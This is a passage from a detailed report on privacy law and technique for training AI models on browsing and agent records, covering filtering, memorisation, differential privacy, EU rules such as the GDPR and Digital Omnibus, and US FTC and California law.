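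A pattern filter searches for text with a fixed format, such as the nine digits of a US social security number. A model filter uses the context, so it can also recognise that "the lump was benign" is medical. OpenAI's filters were meant to remove identity numbers, passwords, medical and financial records, addresses, and account recovery details. OpenAI gave these as examples and did not mention names, phone numbers or email addresses. It also did not say which method it used or how often the filters failed.

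A filter that catches 99.9% of sensitive details would still miss 10,000 out of ten million. A stricter filter would catch more but would also remove harmless text that the model needs, such as a shoe's product number. Even removing every identifier would leave clues about the person. Vekaria and colleagues cite research in which a language model guessed personal attributes from people's online posts with 85% accuracy.

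OpenAI promised to delete page contents at once and summaries within a week. This would limit what a thief or a curious employee could find later, but the memories made from the summaries remained. Users could delete those memories by deleting the related browsing history, but OpenAI did not explain what happened if a memory had already informed a chat that was available for training. It also did not say how long it kept pages collected under "Include web browsing". If OpenAI trained on those pages, it must have kept them under different rules, because a page deleted after a few seconds could not have become a training example.

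A developer can replace the account name with a random number before its staff or training programs receive the record. Atlas memories could not work this way, because they were meant to tell ChatGPT about a particular user. It is feasible for training data, but the Mozilla results show that a long history under one random number can still be matched to a person. Giving each errand a new number would help, because short histories are harder to match, but not if the text still contained the delivery address. European law has its own test for when such a record counts as anonymous.

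The developer can aggregate many users' records into statistics, such as the share of shoppers who reject an agent's first choice of shoes. This protects individuals if the groups are large enough, since a statistic about one person is that person's data. When the Mozilla researchers studied trackers, they dropped any that 5,000 or fewer users had encountered. A developer can use statistics to decide which tasks a model should practise, but they contain no sequence of pages and clicks for the model to imitate. OpenAI did not mention aggregation in its description of browser memories.

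### What a trained model can repeat

Personal information that gets past these safeguards may end up in the model. In next-word training, a model can predict most sentences from general patterns of language, but no pattern predicts that a certain person lives at 14 Mill Lane, so the model can predict that reliably only by storing it. Researchers call it *memorisation* when a model can reproduce such text from its training data.

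In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise a passage the more often it occurs in the training data. A longer prompt from the original text also makes extraction more likely to work.

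Memorisation can be uneven. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. Popular books are probably memorised more because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web.

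Few people's private pages are copied across the web, which should reduce the risk, but browsing records also repeat personal information. A shopper's name and address can appear on every checkout page, order confirmation and account page. Removing duplicate pages may not catch this repetition, because the rest of each page is different. None of these studies tested a model trained on browsing records, so the actual rate is unknown.

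The training method also affects how much personal information the model memorises. In behaviour cloning, the model learns to imitate recorded actions, which may include typing the user's address. Reinforcement learning gives the model no text to copy, so it probably memorises less from each record. The developer can leave typed personal details out of the loss or replace them with placeholders, as rtrvr did in its sample runs.

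### Differential privacy

Filters depend on recognising what is sensitive. *Differential privacy* avoids this by limiting how much any one part of the data can change the result of training, whatever it contains. The limit is a number called epsilon (ε). Training is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Here e is about 2.718, and the probabilities come from randomness that the developer adds during training. In practice, developers usually also allow a tiny probability, called delta (δ), that goes beyond this limit.

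Suppose a model trained without the shopper's record has a 1% chance of producing some harmful statement about the shopper. With ε = 0.1, including the record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%, and with ε = 2 it is 7.4%. With ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. These are worst cases, and the real change may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers only what the record adds. A model that learned from other people's data that buyers of wide shoes often have bunions could still guess that this shopper has them.

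To hide the contribution of each example, the training program calculates how the example would change the model and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined change from many examples. The noise also makes learning less accurate, especially for rare skills, which few examples support. This is a particular drawback for browsing data, whose main advantage is that it includes unusual websites.

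#### One record or one person

The formula does not specify what counts as a record. If a record is a single page, the guarantee limits only the effect of adding or removing that page. But a person may contribute thousands of linked pages, and the effects of those pages add up. In the worst case, 20 pages with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 2, so the 1% chance can rise to 7.4%. With 100 pages, the combined ε is 10, and the guarantee provides practically no protection.

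To protect a person, the developer has to treat all of that person's pages, errands and chats as one unit. It must group them by account, limit their combined effect on the model and add enough noise to hide that effect. Heavy users then get the same guarantee as everyone else, but the model learns less from each of them. The developer must also keep track of whose records are whose until training ends, which conflicts with separating records from accounts early.

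Google has used both approaches, though not for browsing records. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences has weaker protection. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Google has protected each user's whole contribution when training the much smaller models that suggest words on its phone keyboard (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, 2023).

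No maker of an AI-run browser appears to have reported training on browsing records with differential privacy. A company that did so would need to publish ε, δ and the unit of protection, because "differential privacy" can mean anything from strong protection of a person to weak protection of one page.

### People who never agreed

Many pages a user views contain information about other people, such as a shared calendar, a class list or a family member's test results. If the user asks an assistant to summarise a friend's email about their divorce, the assistant receives the friend's words. In Vekaria and colleagues' audit, the extensions that collected whole email threads collected every sender's messages, though only the account holder had installed an extension.

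A friend who emails the user cannot change the user's training setting and will usually not know that it exists. In Atlas, the user could hide the email site from ChatGPT, but the friend had to rely on them to do it. OpenAI did not say whether its filters treated information about other people differently from information about the user.

Separating records from the account protects the friend even less, because it removes the shopper's identity but can leave the friend's name at the bottom of the email. Differential privacy can also give people like the friend weaker protection if the protected unit is an account. Suppose someone emails 30 colleagues about an illness, and all 30 ask an assistant to summarise the email. An ε of 0.1 for each account gives each colleague strong protection, but the combined ε for the sender's information is 3 in the worst case. A 1% chance of the model revealing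 the illness could then rise to about 20%.

A developer could reduce the amount of personal information in the training data by excluding email, messaging and shared documents. Or it could keep the agent's actions on those pages, such as opening the newest message and clicking "Reply", and replace the text with invented messages. The model could then still learn how to operate an inbox, but it would learn less about which reply suits which message, because that depends on what the real messages said.

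## European law on training with browsing data

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, covers reading a browsing record from the user's device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then covers what the company does with the record if someone could identify the person it relates to. The Digital Markets Act adds a restriction that affects Google, and the AI Act requires developers to publish some information about their training data.

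### Reading from the user's device

Under Article 5(3), a company needs a user's consent to store information on the user's device or read information from it. The exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The rule extends beyond cookies and personal data, so it applies when a browser sends its maker the browsing history or the contents of a tab.

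Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find running shoes. The company has to receive the shop's page so that its model can choose the next click, which makes the access strictly necessary. Training on the page is not strictly necessary, because OpenAI, Google and Perplexity provide much the same service to business customers without training on their data.

A company could argue that it reads the page only once, to complete the user's task, and trains on the copy already on its servers, so Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers the reading and only the GDPR covers the training. But in 2012, European regulators advised that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from consent only if each purpose would be exempt on its own. By the same logic, a company that reads pages partly to collect training data would have to get the user's consent first. No court appears to have decided whether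 this reasoning applies to AI agents.

The browser's maker has a weaker case for collecting pages without consent when the user is only reading them. A browser can display a page without sending it to the company, so sending it for training needs consent. A feature like Atlas's browser memories might count as an explicitly requested service if the user turned it on, but it probably wouldn't if it was on by default.

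Consent must meet the GDPR's standard, so it must be free, specific and informed, and the user must express it through a clear action. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about the lottery website Planet49, that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. A training setting that is on by default fails this standard for the same reason. Atlas's "Include web browsing" setting, which users had to turn on, could have produced valid consent if OpenAI explained it clearly enough.

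Article 5(3) matters much less for OpenAI's cloud browser, because the pages load on OpenAI's computer and the company reads little from the user's device. The GDPR applies in either case.

### The legal basis for training

The GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. Completing an errand and training a model are different purposes. A company can name both from the start, or it can collect the data for the errand and argue later that training is compatible. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how the company got the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist.

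A company that names training as a purpose also needs a legal basis for it. The realistic options are consent and *legitimate interests*, which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

For European users, Google's legal basis for answering requests and running Gemini's features is its contract with the user. To develop its services and machine learning technologies, it relies on legitimate interests, which it says it shares with its users. It relies on consent only for certain features, such as Memory and the use of voice recordings to improve its services. The same notice covers Gemini in Chrome, so Google's position is that it may train on saved browser activity without first asking for consent.

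In its *Europe privacy policy* of 24 August 2026, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training models, but on consent for personalising adverts using a person's past chats. It therefore asks European users before using their chats to choose adverts for them, but they have to find a setting to keep those chats out of training.

In its August policy, OpenAI leaves open the possibility of training on pages that someone only reads in its built-in browser, but does not state that it does so. It says it may collect data from the browser, depending on the user's controls, and classes this as usage data. It also says it may use such data to improve its services, but its examples of training mention only content that users share, public web content and data from partners.

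### The three-step test

A company that claims a legitimate interest must show that it passes a legal test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how this test applies to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The Irish authority, which requested the opinion, normally leads cross-border investigations of Google and OpenAI because both make an Irish subsidiary responsible for users in the European Economic Area.

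The company must pass all three steps:

1. It pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative.
2. It needs the personal data for that interest, because no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not override the company's interest.

#### A task the user requested

A developer training an agent to run errands can easily meet the first step, which is to identify a legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users can be a legitimate interest, and a shopping agent is not very different. "Improving our services" would be less convincing because a vague interest is harder to weigh.

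The second step, necessity, is harder to pass. If a model could reach the same goal without personal data, the EDPB considers using it unnecessary. Microsoft's small models completed most of their test tasks on popular websites after training mainly on invented ones, which weakens a developer's claim to need records of real shopping. The claim is stronger for the websites of clinics, schools and council services, which are difficult to copy. But records from those sites are also the most private, so they are the most likely to fail the third step.

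The third step depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. The shopper asked the agent for help, knows that it read the shop's page, and may expect the company to learn from a wrong choice. These facts favour the company. But a sentence in the privacy policy is not enough by itself to establish that expectation. The EDPB also distinguishes between adapting a service to one user and changing the model for all customers, and people may expect the first without thinking of the second.

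A company can improve its legal position with safeguards that the law doesn't require. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before the processing starts. Google and OpenAI both let users opt out without giving a reason. But Gemini users who opt out lose Google Workspace and the remote browser, so it is hard to call Google's opt-out unconditional.

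Training on records of ordinary errands could probably comply with European law if personal details were removed and users had a real opportunity to refuse. Using data about other people mentioned on the pages is a separate problem. Google relies on legitimate interests to process such data when, for example, a user asks for a summary of a named contact's email. This is reasonable for producing the summary, but the contact has no relationship with Gemini and no reason to expect that the email might help train it.

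#### A page the user merely read

Each step after the first is harder to satisfy for a page that the user never showed to the assistant. Such a page contains no request and no mistake by an agent, so it teaches a model little about carrying out tasks. If the page is public, a crawler could collect it without recording who read it. The user was also dealing with the website and may not have thought of the browser's maker as a participant.

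The Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned Facebook's collection of data about its users' activity on other websites and apps. The court did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest. But as the EDPB notes, it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, given the scale and impact of the processing and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. A browser can access more of what a person reads than Facebook could, so a developer would probably need consent to train on these pages.

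In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne reached a decision more favourable to companies, refusing a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis, but this was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings. The posts were already public, and Meta had told users in advance how to object. Neither condition normally holds for a page that someone reads while signed in to a clinic's website.

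### Health and other sensitive information

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. The main exceptions that could apply are for explicit consent and for data that the person has clearly chosen to make public; there is no exception for legitimate interests.

Browsing easily reveals sensitive information. In the Meta case, the court held that data about visits to websites can fall under Article 9 if it reveals, for example, someone's health, and that visiting a site does not make that information public. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's prohibition. The EDPB repeats this last rule for AI models.

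The legal protection of health and religious data is a serious obstacle for a developer that collects entire browsing histories. Almost any large collection will include a search for a symptom or a visit to a church's website, and no filter catches every one. Records of errands that an AI agent runs for a user are easier to handle, because the developer can keep shopping sites and leave out health sites. But a shopper who asks for shoes that won't hurt their bunions still discloses a medical condition. The shopper's explicit consent would cover that, but could not cover a friend's illness mentioned in an email that the agent reads.

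### When a dataset or model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. To decide whether a dataset is anonymous, regulators consider whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. The Mozilla study showed that browsing histories stored under random numbers do badly on the first two criteria. The GDPR covers such records because they are *pseudonymous*, meaning that they carry no name but someone could still work out whose they are.

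A trained model holds no list of records, so the EDPB has adapted the test. The model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The assessment must cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities would therefore expect more thorough testing of a model that the public can use than of one only employees can use.

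A model trained on the agent's shopping tasks could meet the requirement if it learned from the clicks, with placeholders replacing the shopper's name and address. A model trained to predict the text of pages that people read would be less likely to meet it, because it could memorise passages from them. The requirement covers every person, so a low average rate of memorisation is not enough if the model can reproduce one patient's letter.

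The burden of proof is on the company, which should document where the data came from, what it removed and how it tested the model against known attacks. The EDPB notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. Differential privacy counts in the company's favour, but a guarantee for each page would be much less persuasive than one for each person. If the authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

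### Changing one's mind after training

Users can withdraw consent at any time. The company must then stop using the data, but the withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, users can object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Turning off a training setting is simpler because users don't have to give a reason, but it usually affects only later data. Someone who wants earlier records excluded from the next training run should therefore also object or request erasure.

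Erasing a record from the dataset keeps it out of future models but does not change a model already trained on it. If that model is anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. Otherwise, the right to erasure should in principle extend to the personal data in the model, but nobody can look up one shopper's address among billions of parameters and delete it. The developer could block the address in the model's answers, try to suppress it with further training, or retrain the model without the record. Blocking takes the least work but leaves the information in the model.

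OpenAI's promise to delete data does not cover records that it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details. If a record is truly anonymous, the user no longer has a right to have it erased. If the pages in the record still identify the user, the right remains, but OpenAI may be unable to find the record unless the user provides more information.

According to the EDPB, national authorities can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully and order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting a model that millions of people use because of some improperly collected records of shopping for shoes would be hard to justify. Deletion might be easier to justify if the model was trained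 unlawfully on a huge number of medical pages.

The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later operation if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, although an authority could still punish the breach. If the model does contain personal data, another company that deploys it should check how the developer obtained the data. This affects browser makers such as Mozilla and Perplexity, which use models from other companies.

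### Chrome and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act applies to *gatekeepers*, large platform companies that the European Commission has designated. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Google's parent company, and listed Chrome among the company's core platform services.

Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services, or to use that data in another service it provides separately. It must offer users a specific choice, and if they refuse, it may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. It cannot rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. Google's legal basis for training Gemini may therefore be insufficient for data from Chrome.

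Much depends on whether Gemini in Chrome is a separate service from Chrome. Google lists it as one of the Gemini Apps, along with the Gemini website and phone apps, which suggests that page content passes from Chrome to another service. Google could respond that the user shares the page with Gemini directly, so Chrome passes no data to another service. That argument is fair for a tab the user picked, but less convincing for the current tab, which Google shares by default when the user opens Gemini, or for addresses that Gemini takes from the Chrome history.

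In the Cologne case, the court read the ban on combining data narrowly. It found that Meta can put data from different services into one training set without combining it, as long as Meta does not link the data about a particular user. Google could make the same argument, but it would still have to deal with the separate ban on using Chrome data in another service.

### The AI Act's training summary

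OpenAI and Google both disclose the use of user data in the training summaries that the AI Act requires, but neither mentions a browser. Disclosing this use does not give a developer a legal basis for it under the GDPR, and users cannot tell from a summary whether their own records were included. They can ask through the GDPR's right of access, and are more likely to get an answer while the records are still attached to their accounts.

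### The Digital Omnibus

The rules on both training and device access may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. Its changes to AI Act deadlines have been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Its changes to data protection are still under negotiation, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on them on 21 October 2026.

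| Subject | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training under legitimate interests | Possible, but disputed | Article 88c would confirm it and add an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis would confirm it, with the existing right to object |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Prohibited without an exception | New exception for incidental remnants | Similar exception, with a duty to delete what the company finds |
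| Reading from a device | Consent, with two exceptions | Move the cookie rules into the GDPR; websites must respect browser signals | Keep Article 5(3), add exceptions, drop browser signals |

The governments first rejected and later restored an explicit rule on AI training. In February the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported such a rule if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). In March, Latvia complained in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that singling out AI would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. An April compromise text rejected the rule, then numbered Article 88c. By September only a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, recognised legitimate interests for AI. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argued that this did not give businesses enough certainty. A month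 later the rule was back in the binding text as Article 88bis.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much the article would change. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb describes it as a general permission that would make the interests of AI companies prevail automatically. It argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the rights and duties they refer to already apply. KIberblick argues that because the article refers to the existing legal basis, a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people affected.

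If the narrower reading is right, the first step of the test would be easier for a developer, but the developer would still have to justify training on pages that someone merely read. One safeguard has become weaker since the Commission's proposal, which included an unconditional right to object, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. People who use the existing right must give reasons, but the Council would extend that right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

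The exception for sensitive data might help browser makers less than it seems, because it covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally, not data collected on purpose. A developer that excluded health sites but missed a few pages would have a good case, but one that kept everything its users read should have expected to collect medical letters. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from other companies.

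The Council's new exceptions for device access include anonymous audience measurement, technical security and the measurement of adverts that match the page's content, but none covers AI training. So even if the Omnibus made it easier to train on data that a company already holds, a browser maker would still need consent to take a user's history from the device for that purpose. Users could refuse with one click, and the company could not ask again for four months.

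The Council would also change the rules on pseudonymous data. Records would not count as personal data for a company that received them and could not identify anyone from them. A developer that buys agent trajectories could benefit, but only if the pages in them did not reveal who the person was. The company that collected the records would usually remain bound by the GDPR.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In early October, Parliament's political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a text, after which member states would have two years to put the changes to Article 5(3) into national law.

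### The Italian case and enforcement

The most prominent European case on AI training ended without settling whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had no legal basis for the training, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. Its other findings included an inadequate privacy policy and a lack of age checks.

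OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The full reasoning followed in May. The court accepted the first ground, on the Garante's jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine. It therefore never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains. Under Italian procedure, such a judgment can be challenged further only on points of law before the Court of Cassation, the country's highest court.

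The annulment leaves other companies very little enforcement to learn from, though it does not mean that OpenAI's training was lawful. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its title as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". No European authority appears to have published a decision about training on data from an AI-run browser. Oliveira and colleagues sent data protection authorities their findings about nine AI assistants, but the findings concern chats leaking to trackers. A complaint about Gemini in Chrome or OpenAI's browsers would probably go to the Irish authority, which would have to apply the test that it asked the EDPB to explain.

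## United States law on training with browsing data

Unlike the European Union, the United States does not usually require a developer to have a legal basis before it trains on someone's browsing record, because Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. The limits in the United States come mainly from the developer's own promises, from state laws and from lawsuits.

### Congress and the states in 2026

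House Republicans introduced a general privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026), it would let people opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Those opt-outs would not affect a browser maker that keeps browsing records and trains its own model on them, although the bill would require companies to limit the data they collect.

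The bill has little chance of passing soon. LegiScan lists it as pending in committee (*SECURE Data Act*, 2026), and a director of the privacy association IAPP called the chances of a comprehensive law in 2026 "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). Similar bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states didn't want a federal law to override their own.

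The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules displace state AI laws that conflict with them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither document is a statute, and EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

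A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, so state privacy statutes would probably remain in force.

New state privacy laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Connecticut has one of the few provisions that deal with training directly. Since July 2026, companies covered by its privacy law have had to disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, but they do not have to offer people a choice about it.

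### Promises the FTC can enforce

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

The FTC's main case about browsing data involved Avast, which makes antivirus software and browser extensions. Avast promised to "shield your privacy" while its products recorded people's searches and the pages they visited. The FTC alleged that from 2014 to 2020, Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold these records to more than 100 customers for tens of millions of dollars. According to the FTC's *Avast Limited et al.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2024), Avast tried to remove identifying details before selling the records, but its method was not good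 enough. Some of the data feeds listed every page visited, with exact times and a permanent identifier for the browser. The FTC said when it announced the case that one contract allowed the advertising group Omnicom to combine the records with data brokers' information about individual users.

The FTC made three charges against Avast. It alleged that Avast unfairly collected detailed browsing records, stored them indefinitely and sold them without adequate notice or consent. It also alleged that Avast was deceptive in promising privacy without disclosing the sales, and in claiming that any data it passed on was aggregate and anonymous.

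Avast settled for $16.5 million, and the FTC made the order final in June 2024. The order bans Avast from selling browsing data from its own-brand products for advertising. It also required Avast to delete the data Jumpshot had received and any models or algorithms derived from it, notify users, and submit to outside privacy assessments for 20 years. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote that browsing data "warrants heightened protection" and that selling or sharing it without people's permission may be illegal. However, a settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and no court ruled on the unfairness charge.

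Unlike Avast, a browser maker that openly trains its own model on browsing data does not sell the data or hide how it uses it. Selling agent trajectories is closer to what Avast did. rtrvr, for example, does not mention in its offer whether users agreed to the sale. If rtrvr had promised its users privacy, the FTC could bring a similar deception charge. But the ban in Avast's order covers only sales for advertising, so it would not by itself stop a sale to an AI developer.

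#### Changing the terms afterwards

A company may also collect data under one promise and later want to use it for something else. In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), the FTC warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) reports.

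A blog post is not a binding rule, but the FTC had taken the same position two decades earlier. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) traces the warning to a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with other companies. The FTC brought that case under a Republican chair, so support for the principle has not been limited to one party.

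It therefore matters whether the data was collected before or after the terms changed. OpenAI said that by default it would not train on pages Atlas users merely read. If it had kept any of those pages and now trained on them under broader terms, it would be doing roughly what Gateway did. Collecting new pages under new, clearly announced terms would be much easier to defend. When Perplexity added Comet's browsing history to its privacy notice in July 2026, the main legal risk would likewise have been applying the new notice to older records.

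#### Deleting a model

The FTC can also demand that a company delete what it built with wrongly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC used it again against Everalbum, a photo app, which had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. The remedy is meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it has deleted.

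For a large AI developer, having to delete a model would cost far more than the $16.5 million Avast paid. But Everalbum's software had one narrow use, and the FTC appears never to have ordered a company to delete a large general-purpose model. A browser maker could argue that its browsing records were a tiny part of the training data and that retraining without them would be enough.

The current FTC has not renounced the remedy but seems reluctant to use it. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which it accused of breaking its privacy promises by giving an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos. Inside Privacy's *FTC alleges OkCupid data sharing amounted to a deceptive practice* identifies the company as Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. The terms the FTC announced only prohibit further misrepresentations and do not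 require payment or the deletion of data or models. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that OkCupid, unlike companies in many earlier cases, does not have to notify users or set up a compliance programme.

On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). The OkCupid dispute went back to 2014, which may partly explain the light terms. An earlier commission might well have asked for more, because the case involved personal photos that went to an AI company against an explicit promise.

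The FTC has also become more cautious about calling AI products unfair. It reopened and set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it brings another unfairness claim (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). Such a requirement would make it harder to repeat the first Avast charge against a company that only trains on browsing data, because the injury is less obvious than when a company sells the data to brokers.

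The FTC still pursues deception. In August 2026 it finalised settlements totalling $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two other firms (FTC, 2026). The firms had sold a marketing service that supposedly listened to people through their devices, and had told customers that those people had opted in. In fact the service didn't listen to anyone, and the firms were reselling email lists. The supposed consent was in the terms people have to accept to use an app, and the FTC rejected the idea that clicking through such terms amounts to opting in to something so invasive. A company that described users who never changed a setting as having "opted in" to AI training would therefore be taking a risk, though this does not mean that default consent to training is invalid.

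### California's statutes

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights against most large companies that handle their data. A company must tell people what data it collects and why, either before or when it collects it. People can opt out of the sale of their data and of its "sharing", which the law defines as passing it to others for advertising based on people's activity across different websites and services.

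A developer that trains its own model on its own users' records neither sells nor shares them in this sense, so the opt-out doesn't apply. It would apply if the developer sold the records to another AI company.

California also lets people limit the use of *sensitive* information, including health data, religious beliefs, account passwords and the contents of emails and text messages not addressed to the company. An agent that reads a clinic's website or an inbox will therefore often handle sensitive information. But people cannot limit uses they would reasonably expect the service to need, or uses for certain other purposes, such as improving the company's own service. Developers would probably argue that training counts as improving the service. This is plausible if the emails are used to make a model better at operating inboxes, but less so if they are used to train a model for unrelated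 products.

Residents can also ask a company to delete information it collected from them. Since 2025 the law has specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. So someone could in principle ask a developer to remove an address that a model had memorised, although the law does not specify how to remove it. The state's attorney general and its privacy agency enforce these rights. People generally cannot sue over violations, except after certain data breaches.

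#### The opt-out signal

From 1 January 2027, a law known as AB 566 requires companies that make browsers to include an easy-to-find setting that sends an opt-out signal to the websites a person visits. Websites covered by the privacy act must treat the signal as a request not to sell or share the person's data, so people don't have to opt out on each one.

The signal does not stop the browser's maker from training on what a person reads, because it legally restricts only the sale and sharing of data. If someone uses Chrome to visit a shop, the signal opts them out of having the shop pass on their data for advertising, but it does not cover Google's use of the data to train Gemini. Even on Google's own sites, the signal restricts only Google's sale and sharing of the data. A user could reasonably think that a switch labelled "opt out" in an AI-run browser covers training, so a careful company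 would explain that it doesn't.

The law also leaves unclear which products it covers. It defines a browser as software that people use to find, access and navigate websites. The built-in browser in the ChatGPT app seems to fit. A cloud browser operated mostly by an agent is a harder case, because the person using it may never navigate to a website.

#### Disclosing training data

AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must describe the data's sources and types, give the approximate number of data points, and state when they collected the data and whether it includes personal information.

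This could reveal more than Connecticut's one-line statement, but the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic were vague. A developer can also disclose that it used personal information from users of its services without mentioning a browser. The law therefore gives the shopper no way to learn whether a model was trained on records like that of the shoe errand, and no right to object if it was.

### What a reasonable user would understand

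Users can also sue under older laws on privacy, contracts and wiretapping. Consent is a defence to most of these claims, so the cases often depend on what the user agreed to.

The most relevant case is *Calhoun v. Google*, brought by people who used Chrome without synchronising it with a Google account. In its privacy notice for Chrome, Google said it would not receive personal information stored by the browser unless users turned on synchronisation. The plaintiffs alleged that Google received their browsing history, IP addresses and cookie identifiers anyway. Google answered that they had accepted its general privacy policy, which disclosed this collection.

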